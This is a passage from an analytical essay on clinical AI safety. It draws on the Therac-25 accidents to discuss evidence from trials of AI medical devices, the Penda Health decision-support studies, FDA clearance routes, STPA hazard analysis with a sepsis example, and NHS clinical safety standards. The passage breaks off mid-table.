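Chance cannot explain a difference that large, but submarines and how the Navy maintained them also changed over those decades. The record shows that an organization can be very safe without probability estimates, but not how much of the improvement came from banning them. The program rejects numerical forecasts that cannot be verified, but it accepts other quantitative evidence.

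Leveson reports that engineers who defend risk assessment often argue that they cannot make decisions without it. She calls this untrue and cites SUBSAFE as a counterexample, but the argument has some merit. A manufacturer with a limited budget might have to choose between a second radiation detector and a better turntable sensor. Someone must judge which would prevent more harm, and a written estimate at least lets others criticize that judgment.

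In its later safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL assigned software a "generic failure rate" of 10^-4 per hour and justified the figure by the software's past performance, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article. Leveson and Turner compared this to using one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. But they agreed with AECL that the fault trees were valuable for showing which failures, alone or together, could cause harm. The analysis led to ten hardware changes, including backup interlocks for scanning and beam energy. Much of that benefit came from tracing how an accident could happen, which does not require estimating its probability.

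*Risk Estimation and the Therac-25 Accidents* (2020), a post on a personal blog, offers a more limited defense of risk estimates. It suggests using them as a sort of lie-detector test, where the number matters less than the questions it prompts. This would have been useful at Yakima. If the physicist had asked AECL what the factor of 100,000 covered, an honest answer would have been that it covered the turntable switches but not the software.

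Developers of clinical AI usually test a model on real or written cases and report how often it was right. This accuracy score is based on observations, unlike AECL's 10^-11, but it can also leave out the part of the system's behavior that would hurt someone.

### Right diagnosis, unsafe steps

A common test gives an AI system a complete case and checks its final diagnosis. In a hospital, doctors have to act before they have all the information, and a patient can come to harm while they are still working out the diagnosis. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, measured how often AI systems would have put patients at risk on the way to a diagnosis.

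The study used 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a teaching hospital in China, 96 from MIMIC-IV, a collection of American hospital records, and 108 written cases from a public benchmark called ASCENT. It replayed each case in stages. At every stage, the system received only the evidence available at that point and its own earlier decisions, then had to recommend tests, treatment and the patient's next step, such as discharge.

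A language model rated each decision for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and separately for whether it was clinically acceptable. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if it scored 2 or 3 for harm. Clinicians rated a sample of the cases without seeing the model's ratings, and the researchers used the clinicians' ratings to correct the overall rates.

Of the Chinese cases in which a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2 percent included at least one potentially unsafe decision before that point. The figure was 76.2 percent for MIMIC-IV and 39.6 percent for ASCENT. In most of the failures, the system omitted an urgent action or reached a conclusion too early. For example, a system could diagnose a heart patient correctly at the end but fail to recommend an anti-clotting drug on the first day.

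The risk accumulates over a hospital stay. The Chinese cases had an average of almost five stages, including the final one. If each decision before the final stage had the same independent chance of being unsafe, a chance of about 19 percent would produce the 55.2 percent figure. On that assumption, a system that made safe decisions four times out of five would still put more than half of these patients at risk at some point.

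A defensible treatment can be risky, so a potentially unsafe decision is not always a mistake. Only 24.8 percent of the Chinese cases with an acceptable diagnosis included a clinically unacceptable decision. The researchers tested their two strongest general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only on the Chinese cases, so the higher rate for MIMIC-IV may partly reflect weaker systems. Nobody carried out the recommendations, and a doctor might have corrected many of them. Raters would have to score doctors' decisions in the same way to compare the systems with doctors.

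Still, the systems in the study with the most accurate final diagnoses did not always make the safest decisions, so a hospital that chose a product by its diagnostic score could pick a more dangerous one.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happened when someone caught a system's first error. Simply rejecting the decision fixed 24.8 percent of the errors, while explaining the problem and the correct action fixed 73.6 percent. But the system introduced a new, potentially unsafe element after 30.2 percent of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7 percent of the simple rejections. A clinician who corrects an assistant would therefore also need to check its next recommendations.

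### Right once or right every time

A single accuracy score can also hide how much a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Suppose one model always gets the same 3 questions in 100 wrong, while another has a 3 percent chance of getting any question wrong each time it is asked. Both average 97 percent on a single try. If a tester asks every question five times, the first model answers 97 percent of the questions correctly all five times, but the second does so for only about 86 percent (0.97^5).

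A hospital could learn where the first model fails and stop using it for those cases. It could not do that with the second, which might give one doctor the right dose and another the wrong dose for the same patient. To tell the two apart before use, a hospital could give each model every test case several times, worded slightly differently each time, and count a case as passed only if every answer was safe.

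### Premarket notification, then and now

The Therac-25 reached American hospitals through premarket notification (the 510(k) route), so AECL had to show only that the machine was substantially equivalent, in safety and effectiveness, to a product already on sale. Otherwise the machine would have needed premarket approval, for which companies must now provide clinical evidence.

The Therac-25 did the same job as earlier accelerators, but AECL had moved much of the protection from hardware to software. A reviewer who compared the treatments the machines delivered could easily have missed how much that change mattered.

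Most AI medical devices now also go through premarket notification. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) counted 1,247 products on the FDA's list of AI devices in December 2025, and about 94 percent had taken this route. The number is growing quickly. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,430 authorizations between 1995 and the end of 2025, 331 of them in 2025 alone. Neither count includes decision-support software that the law exempts from device rules.

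Equivalence is a reasonable standard when a product changes little and its predecessor has a good record. Requiring a large trial for every minor improvement would delay useful products. Equivalence is less reassuring for learned models, because two image-reading models with the same purpose and similar accuracy may miss disease in different patients. The comparisons also form chains, in which the FDA clears one product because it resembles a second, which it cleared because it resembled a third. If nobody tested the oldest product's effect on patients, the newer ones may lack that evidence too.

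The FDA requires some testing. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes research in which clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 AI devices, or 56 percent, when the FDA cleared them. Such a study may measure only how accurately a device reads scans, not what happens to the patients.

### Trials of authorized AI devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for stronger evidence from studies of patient outcomes such as death or readmission. They listed the AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and searched a medical research database for each device's name together with such outcomes. They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's online device summaries and looked for publications from those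 trials.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A linked registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial that evaluated patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned each trial before collecting the data, but its table classifies four as retrospective. In 28 of the 34, the main result was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

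Most of the trials were also small, with 25 enrolling fewer than 500 people. By the rule of three, even a trial of 500 people with no serious harm would be no better evidence about rare dangers than Tyler's record before March 1986.

However, the paper's title claims more than its search can support. The researchers found trials through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, some of which were not accessible in full. A trial that university researchers began after a device went on sale would often be missing. Manufacturers sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, as one would expect from a search that starts with documents about manufacturers' applications. The search for published outcomes might have caught some of the missing trials, but it was automated and depended on device and company names.

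*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 8,532 AI-related trials in the trial registry, spanning more than two decades. That number isn't comparable either, because it comes from a keyword search and includes planned and ongoing trials, as well as trials of systems the FDA never authorized. More than 34 authorized devices probably have trial evidence, but the number would have to be many times higher for most devices to have any.

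Abulibdeh and colleagues did not examine devices without AI, so they cannot say whether AI devices have less evidence behind them than other devices that took the same route. They propose testing first on diverse past records, then in a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and afterwards in a trial of at least 2,000 people at several hospitals. Even this last trial could miss a fairly common benefit or harm, as a much larger trial in Kenya shows.

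### The Penda Health study

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. In 2025 Penda gave some clinical officers AI Consult, a tool that sent their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as they worked. A green mark meant the model had flagged no problems, and a yellow mark came with optional advice. A red alert interrupted the clinical officer, who had to acknowledge it but could keep the original decision.

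*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety check of an earlier version of the system. Penda's staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough information to judge. By the rule of three, up to 3 percent of the answers could still have been unsafe. The later version handled more than 8,000 requests a day, so a 3 percent rate would mean more than 240 unsafe answers daily.

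For the main study, Penda randomly assigned half the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics to use AI Consult. The comparison covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. (The paper's headline total, 39,849, is slightly higher than the two groups combined.) Then 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
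|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the 12.7 percent reduction, this implies that the raters found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. The absolute improvement was large, but most of the errors remained.

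The result also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, when clinical officers had training but no continuing support, treatment errors fell by only 4.3 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached staff individually, and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The larger reductions in the table come from the following seven weeks. Another clinic that installed the same software without this support might get a result closer to the first month's.

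The raters also saw only the written record. AI Consult encouraged clinical officers to write longer notes, and better notes can make care look better even if the patient received the same treatment. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on which records contained errors. OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors, and selected the physicians on the panel, but the physicians were not told which visits involved AI, which limited any bias in their ratings.

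About a week after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference, and only about 39 percent of patients answered.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three AI-group cases, they thought its warnings could have prevented or reduced the harm if someone had seen or followed them. One involved an infant who died after the model recommended oxygen, at a time when red alerts did not appear reliably on the screen. In three others, the tool missed the problem, which in one case was a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. These reports cover only harm that somebody noticed and connected to the visit.

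### The randomized trial that followed

A later trial tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0 percent).

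The estimate reversed direction after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinical officers. The odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment mattered because the trial assigned staff rather than patients, so some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The clinic at Zimmerman, for example, had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. If treatment fails more often at a clinic like this, the unadjusted figures make the tool look worse than it is.

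The trial therefore neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. Assigning clinical officers instead of individual patients would require even more patients.

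The evidence about clinicians' decisions is also mixed. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from one of the institutions behind the research, emphasizes the better decisions. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. But the researchers found no clear difference in most of the specific decisions they checked, such as whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly or patients with high blood pressure started treatment. The exception was that clinical officers with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, 50 percent compared with 54 percent. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but the tool may have improved clinicians' notes more than the care patients received.

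The advice was usually sound. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 3.1 percent somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1 percent clearly so. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent, and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel thought their choice was justified in only 28.4 percent of cases. Clinicians in the automation bias experiments trusted wrong advice too much, but these clinical officers more often failed to act on good advice.

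During the trial, 14 patients in the AI group died or were admitted to the hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Independent reviewers attributed none of these deaths or admissions to the tool. The numbers are too small to rule out a rare danger, but they are much better evidence than a manufacturer's calculation, because researchers followed patients in both groups and looked for harm.

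The evidence also applies to one version of the tool. According to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the trial used GPT-4o, the same model as the earlier study. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda could easily replace the model. A newer model might give better advice, but it might also make different mistakes. Rerunning the 1,000 cases the panel had already reviewed would show how the advice had changed, but not whether clinical officers would follow it or whether patients would recover sooner.

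## Finding hazards before a system is used

Trials like the ones in Kenya measure the effects of existing software. In her 2017 look back at the Therac-25, Leveson argued that safety work should start much earlier. She wrote that creating software before identifying its safety requirements should count as malpractice, and that finding those requirements takes a careful analysis of the whole system's hazards. By then she had developed a method for such analysis.

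### Safety as a problem of control

The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, describes the method and the theory behind it, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older accounts of accidents describe a chain of failures, each causing the next, so engineers try to make the parts more reliable or put barriers between them. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens because nobody and nothing kept the system within safe limits, whether or not a part broke.

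In STAMP, a *controller* is a person, program or organization that gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses commands using a *process model*, which is its information about what it controls. If that information is wrong, a controller that works perfectly can still give a dangerous command.

Leveson and Thomas give the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. Engineers expected the sensors to also produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and turned off the engines about 40 meters above the surface.

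The first overdose at Tyler fits this description well. The operator, the task that moved the turntable and the routine that set the beam each responded appropriately to the information they had about the machine, but that information was not the same for all three.

### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method that Leveson built on this theory. It has four steps:

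1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people involved find unacceptable, such as a death. A hazard counts if it would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Turning each hazard around gives a constraint, a condition the system must maintain.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up.
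3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts work out when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for the wrong length of time.
4. **Find the scenarios.** The analysts look for reasons why a controller might act unsafely, such as late feedback, or why someone might not carry out a safe command.

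A fault tree, like the one AECL drew up in 1983, also works backwards, but through combinations of failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works forwards. Analysts list how each step of a process could fail. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it happens, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to decide which failures need attention. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 published analyses of X-ray treatment. Of these, 48 used standard FMEA and six used STPA.

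FMEA would have suited the fault that AECL suspected after the Hamilton overdose, a turntable switch that gave a false reading. Such a fault might score 2 for frequency, 10 for harm and 6 for difficulty of detection. The product is 120, above the cutoff of 100 that several of the reviewed studies used.

The editing fault at Tyler would have been easier to miss. "Operator enters the wrong mode" is an obvious failure to list, but analysts might have given it a low score because the operator could see and correct the mistake. At Tyler, correcting the mistake created the hazard. Hindmarsh and colleagues warn that an analysis with overly broad steps can miss problems as small as one wrong keystroke, citing the Therac-25 as an example.

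A fault tree could have included the Tyler fault, but AECL left programming errors out of its tree, so the company had no reason to look for causes in the program.

With STPA, the analysts would have started from the command "turn the beam on" and listed the conditions that make it dangerous, including a beam current set for X-rays without the target in place. They would then have looked for ways the software's information about the beam or the turntable could be out of date. Even if nobody had thought of a fast edit, this could have led to a requirement to compare the actual beam settings with the actual turntable position just before firing.

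STPA would probably not have revealed the one-byte counter behind the second Yakima overdose, because the counter was a detail of the code. It could have produced the requirement that the beam must never come on with the turntable in the field-light position. But a test of that requirement would usually have passed, because the software skipped its check only once in 256 passes. Engineers would also have had to decide not to rely on software alone to enforce the requirement. This is easier to see now than it would have been in 1982.

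Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some comparisons the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only those using STPA found its cause. Blind comparisons like these are a good test, but the claim comes from the method's developers, and their handbook mostly refers readers to presentations at their own workshops.

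One study in the radiotherapy review applied both methods to the same highly focused form of radiation treatment. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. Leveson co-wrote the study, and the counts are hard to compare because a failure mode may have several causes and a longer list doesn't necessarily contain more of the dangers that matter.

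### A sepsis example

Suppose a hospital plans to install software that recommends an antibiotic, a dose and an interval between doses for patients with suspected sepsis. A clinician decides whether to order the drug, and a nurse gives it. The losses to prevent are death or injury from the infection and death or injury from the treatment. There are three main hazards:

- **H1:** A patient with sepsis does not receive an effective antibiotic within the hospital's time limit.
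- **H2:** A patient receives a drug or dose that is dangerous because of an allergy, poor kidney function or another medicine.
- **H3:** A patient keeps receiving an antibiotic after the need for it has ended.

None of these hazard descriptions mentions the software. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving out individual components, because naming one cause at the start makes it easier to overlook the others.

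The next step is the control structure. The patient is at the bottom, and the laboratory provides feedback by testing the patient's blood.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Sends software updates | Error reports and results from the hospital |
| Hospital | Sets antibiotic policy; installs updates; can switch the software off | Incident reports; checks of recommendations against outcomes |
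| Clinician | Orders drugs; orders tests; accepts or rejects recommendations | The patient's condition; laboratory results; the basis for each recommendation |
| Model | Recommends a drug, dose and interval | Vital signs; laboratory results; allergies; drugs already given |
| Nurse | Gives the drug; draws blood | The order; the patient's reaction |

The model has no authority over the clinician, but its recommendation still counts as a command here because people often follow it. Leveson and Thomas stress that including a command in a control structure does not mean it will be obeyed.

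The table shows possible gaps. The vendor learns how patients fared only if the hospital reports it. A nurse's delay in giving a dose is missing from the model's data unless someone records it. Some information may never reach the record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* points out that hospitals cannot electronically record some of the fluid a patient loses. Software might therefore recommend more fluid when the clinician can see that the patient already has too much.

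The third step is to find unsafe versions of each command. The model's recommendation could be unsafe in all four ways:

| Type | Unsafe recommendation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No recommendation appears for a patient with sepsis because one blood test is missing | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The model recommends penicillin for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The model recommends a repeat dose before it has the latest kidney result | H2 |
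| Wrong duration | The model keeps recommending the drug after doctors have ruled out a bacterial infection | H3 |

The clinician's actions need the same analysis. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which applies STPA to algorithms in public services, discusses an official who can overturn a wrong recommendation but doesn't, perhaps because of automation bias, and classes this as failing to provide a needed action. A clinician could also reject good advice. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians considering a sepsis case were skeptical of using AI to choose an antibiotic if the case was uncomplicated. Five people are too few to show how common that attitude is, but the analysis should include it.

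The last step is to explain how an unsafe action, such as the repeat dose, could happen. Suppose a patient's kidney test is normal at 6 a.m. By noon she is much sicker, and a nurse draws more blood. At 1 p.m. the laboratory reports that her kidneys are failing. The hospital copies laboratory results to the model's database every four hours, and the next copy is due at 4 p.m. The laboratory, the database and the model all work as designed, but at 2 p.m. the model uses the morning result and recommends another full dose, which her kidneys can no longer clear properly.

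This scenario and two of the other unsafe actions lead to three requirements that a hospital could test before using the software:

1. **Stale data.** Before recommending a repeat dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, the software must check the laboratory's own system for a newer result. If the latest result is more than 12 hours old, or a newer sample is awaiting analysis, the software must withhold the dose and display the reason. Testers can file a new result and request a recommendation one minute later. They can then try results that are 11 and 13 hours old, and disconnect the laboratory's system.
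2. **Missing advice.** If the software cannot make a recommendation for a patient with suspected sepsis, it must display a notice within two minutes and list the missing data. Testers can remove each required item from a test patient's record in turn.
3. **Outdated advice.** Within 15 minutes of a final result from a blood culture, which identifies bacteria in the blood, the software must update or withdraw its recommendation and alert the clinician. Testers can file a result showing that the bacteria resist the recommended drug.

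The time limits are examples, and clinicians would have to choose the real ones. The first requirement covers only repeat doses because delaying the first dose to wait for a laboratory result could cause H1. Even for a repeat dose, the clinician must be able to order the drug without the software's advice.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes the same progression from causes to requirements, which can be timing limits, confirmation steps or changes to the screen. Such requirements, like a dose limit, would not stop the model from choosing an antibiotic that looked reasonable but was a poor choice. An analyst can list this choice as an unsafe action, but testing for it requires knowing which drug would have been better.

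### Safety limits for the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues faced that problem with the AI Clinician, a research system for treating sepsis in intensive care. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its developers trained it on past hospital records with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care.

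The researchers followed AMLAS rather than STPA, a related method. AMLAS connects hazards in the whole system to safety requirements for the machine-learning component. Experts do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis, so the team defined four decisions that looked clearly dangerous. They then counted how often clinicians had made those decisions in 984,269 recorded decision points.

| Patient's condition | Decision labelled unsafe | How often clinicians made it in that condition |
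|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 37% |

Overall, clinicians made one of these decisions 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times. It did better than the clinicians in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. The team then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each such decision. The retrained version would have made 18,929 of them, 12 percent fewer than the clinicians.

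Retraining was an improvement, but it removed only about 6 percent of the original system's unsafe recommendations. A penalty makes a learning program less likely to choose an action but doesn't forbid it. The software already has all the measurements that define the four situations, so a separate rule could catch every remaining case. The rule would also catch some correct decisions, so a warning would make more sense than a block, because a few patients, including some with brain injuries, need unusually high blood pressure.

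The label "unsafe" is uncertain. Clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, mostly in patients who were less sick by other measures, so they may have decided to tolerate it. The records probably also included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. Festor and colleagues did not assess how patients fared after the decisions they labelled safe or unsafe, and nobody used the retrained system to treat a patient.

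All four rules also concern giving too little or too much of a drug at one moment. None directly covers wrong timing or duration, which an STPA analyst would have had to consider. The paper suggests that some patients with high blood pressure were on large doses because staff had forgotten to reduce them, which would be an error of duration.

### Recent analyses of AI systems

Others have extended Leveson's ideas to AI more generally. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology drew seven lessons from her work. Dobbe argued that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because harm also depends on the people and institutions around it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that several AI systems could each operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard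 together. According to the paper, errors of timing and duration are likely to be especially hard to control, since AI can act much faster than the people supervising it.

The most detailed recent example for clinicians is *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026), a study of software that helps diagnose disease from images. It analyzes five control actions, such as the software providing a diagnosis and the clinician verifying it, and identifies 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them. These include clinicians misreading an explanation, accepting a diagnosis without checking it, and ignoring the software altogether.

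One proposed remedy was to show clinicians how well different explanations of the same diagnosis agreed. A test on 40 images of moles and melanomas compared two methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result. The overlap between the highlighted areas averaged only 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

The researchers treated agreement of 0.4 or less as a sign of possible trouble. Agreement averaged 0.13 and varied little, so a warning based on that limit would appear for most images, and clinicians would probably learn to dismiss it. The case they chose to illustrate low agreement scored 0.363, well above the average. They acknowledge that disagreement does not mean the diagnosis is wrong, and that two methods can agree on the explanation for a wrong diagnosis. They have not yet tested the design with clinicians.

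### Safety cases in England

In England, two national standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, call for some hazard analysis before a hospital uses health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the organizations that use their products. Both cover clinical decision support. The standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

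The main product of this work is a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* traces the idea to the nuclear industry and contrasts it with approaches that presume a product is safe if it meets technical standards. For the sepsis software, part of the argument might be that outdated kidney results will not lead to a dangerous dose. The evidence would include the stale-data requirement and its test results.

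*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital must also prepare its own. In the sepsis example, both are necessary because the vendor may not know that one hospital copies its laboratory results only every four hours, and the hospital may not know which results the model needs. Clinicians trained in digital safety carry out the assessments, and the hospital must also consider the risks of updating the software and eventually removing it.

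Few hospitals seem to do all this. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations in early 2025, and 204 replied. Among the installed products with assurance data, 17.3 percent had safety case reports for both standards, and 70.1 percent had no documented assurance. The researchers conclude that more than 10,000 products in use lack documented assurance. They apparently reached that number by applying the 70.1 percent to all 14,747 reported installations, although organizations gave full compliance data for only 9,292. They also counted a product once for each organization that uses it.

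If nobody has written down a product's hazards, a hospital will find it harder to know what to recheck after an update. However, neither missing paperwork nor a safety case proves whether the product is safe.

The law helps explain the gap. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes the work as "legally required". The review's background document states more precisely that health bodies must "have regard to" the current standards, which is weaker than having to comply. A change to the law in July 2025 introduced a duty to comply with such standards, and a change in February 2026 made it possible to extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the two standards to use these powers.

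In December 2024, Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* reported that the review had begun. Focus groups in 2025 wanted the standards to remain mandatory and be more strongly enforced, but said they did not adequately cover AI, interactions between complex systems, or monitoring after installation. NHS England consulted on changes from June 29 to September 11, 2026, and plans to publish a summary of the responses with its proposals.

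### Limits of hazard analysis

The results of STPA depend heavily on who does it. The radiotherapy review lists two analyses of the Halcyon treatment machine. The first found 144 unsafe control actions and 385 scenarios, while the second, three years later, found 110 unsafe control actions and 254 scenarios. The same physicist led the first and co-wrote the second. The two analyses may have covered different parts of the work, but analysts also choose which parts to cover.

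Analysts can also misapply the method. Hagiwara and colleagues listed "clinician relies too heavily" on the software as a hazard. Under the handbook's rules, that is a cause, because it describes one component rather than a dangerous state of the whole system. The corresponding constraint, "clinician must not rely too heavily" on the software, gives an engineer nothing definite to build or test. A hazard such as "a patient with melanoma goes home without treatment" would direct attention to other protections, like a second reading.

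The last step of STPA seems to be the hardest to learn. Thomas (2025) proposed a more formal procedure for it in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Reviewers can use a formal procedure to see that a team forgot to consider late feedback, but not to see that the team missed a particular way feedback could be late.

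The work takes time. The table for the sepsis software pairs ten commands with the four types of unsafe action, giving 40 combinations. If half of these turn out to be dangerous and each has five possible causes, the team has 100 scenarios to study. Seven people spending 15 minutes together on each would need 175 hours of staff time, before designing or testing any remedy. Seven is a realistic team size. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes a team of seven that began before its hospital treated anyone with the system and continued through the first year of use. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* describes a core group of eight.

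A large hospital might manage this kind of analysis for a few important systems, but not for every alert. It could save effort by starting with a broad control structure and adding detail only where a mistake could cause serious harm. Vendors could also share their analyses, so that each hospital studied only its own connections and working habits.

There is little evidence that hazard analysis prevents accidents. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that many radiotherapy studies did not clearly report the effect of their analysis. The usual remedies were new procedures, extra checks and more training, which add to the staff's workload. Few studies proposed redesigning the process to remove a danger, and none discussed dropping a precaution that the analysis had shown to be unimportant. Most of these studies used FMEA, so the findings are not specific to STPA.

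The pattern makes sense because hospital staff usually cannot change a vendor's machine and can only add precautions around it, whereas a manufacturer that does hazard analysis early can change the design. This supports Leveson's advice to start before anyone writes the software, but it is not evidence that starting early reduces harm.

Serious accidents are too rare for most hospitals to measure such a reduction. A more practical test would be to give analysts the design of a system that later caused harm, without telling them what happened. One team could use STPA, another FMEA, and a third an ordinary meeting of experienced staff. Repeating this for 30 past incidents would show how often each approach found the real cause and how many hours it took. A team might find more causes by listing hundreds of unlikely scenarios, so the test should also measure whether the team ranked the real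 cause high enough for anyone to act on it.

Language-model assistants make the third step particularly difficult. The sepsis software's main output is a recommendation of a drug, a dose and an interval. An assistant that answers free-form questions might suggest a drug, dismiss a symptom, or summarize a chart and leave out an allergy. Analysts cannot list every possible answer, and a requirement such as "the assistant must not mislead the clinician" has no clear test. They can test the assistant on thousands of questions, but a clinician may ask one unlike any of them.

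The first two steps still work, because the hazards do not depend on how the software produces its advice. A patient with a severe penicillin allergy must not receive penicillin, whether the suggestion comes from a rule, a risk score or a conversation. Analysts can therefore write testable requirements for the parts around the assistant. For example, they can require the hospital's software to send the current allergy list with every treatment question, and the ordering system to check the drug again.

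Those requirements protect against harm from actions that another system can check, such as drug orders. They protect much less when the assistant wrongly reassures a clinician that a patient does not need treatment, because there is no order to check. A hospital could forbid the assistant from answering questions about whether to treat suspected sepsis, but it would then have to test whether the assistant recognizes such questions however clinicians phrase them.

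## Reports of harm, investigation and blame

Hazard analysis will miss some dangers, so manufacturers and hospitals also need to learn from the first patients a system harms. After each Therac-25 overdose, someone at the clinic noticed an injury or a machine behaving oddly. Six accidents still happened over more than 19 months, partly because few people knew about more than one or two of them.

### What AECL heard and what it told others

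In June 1985, Tim Still, the physicist at Kennestone, asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could fire in electron mode without scanning the beam to spread it. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's engineers called back three days later and told him improper scanning was impossible. The patient's oncologists at first attributed her reddened skin to her disease or a normal reaction and kept sending her for treatment on the same machine.

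| Accident | What AECL heard | What AECL answered or passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Kennestone, June 1985 | Still's question; later, a lawsuit | Improper scanning was impossible |
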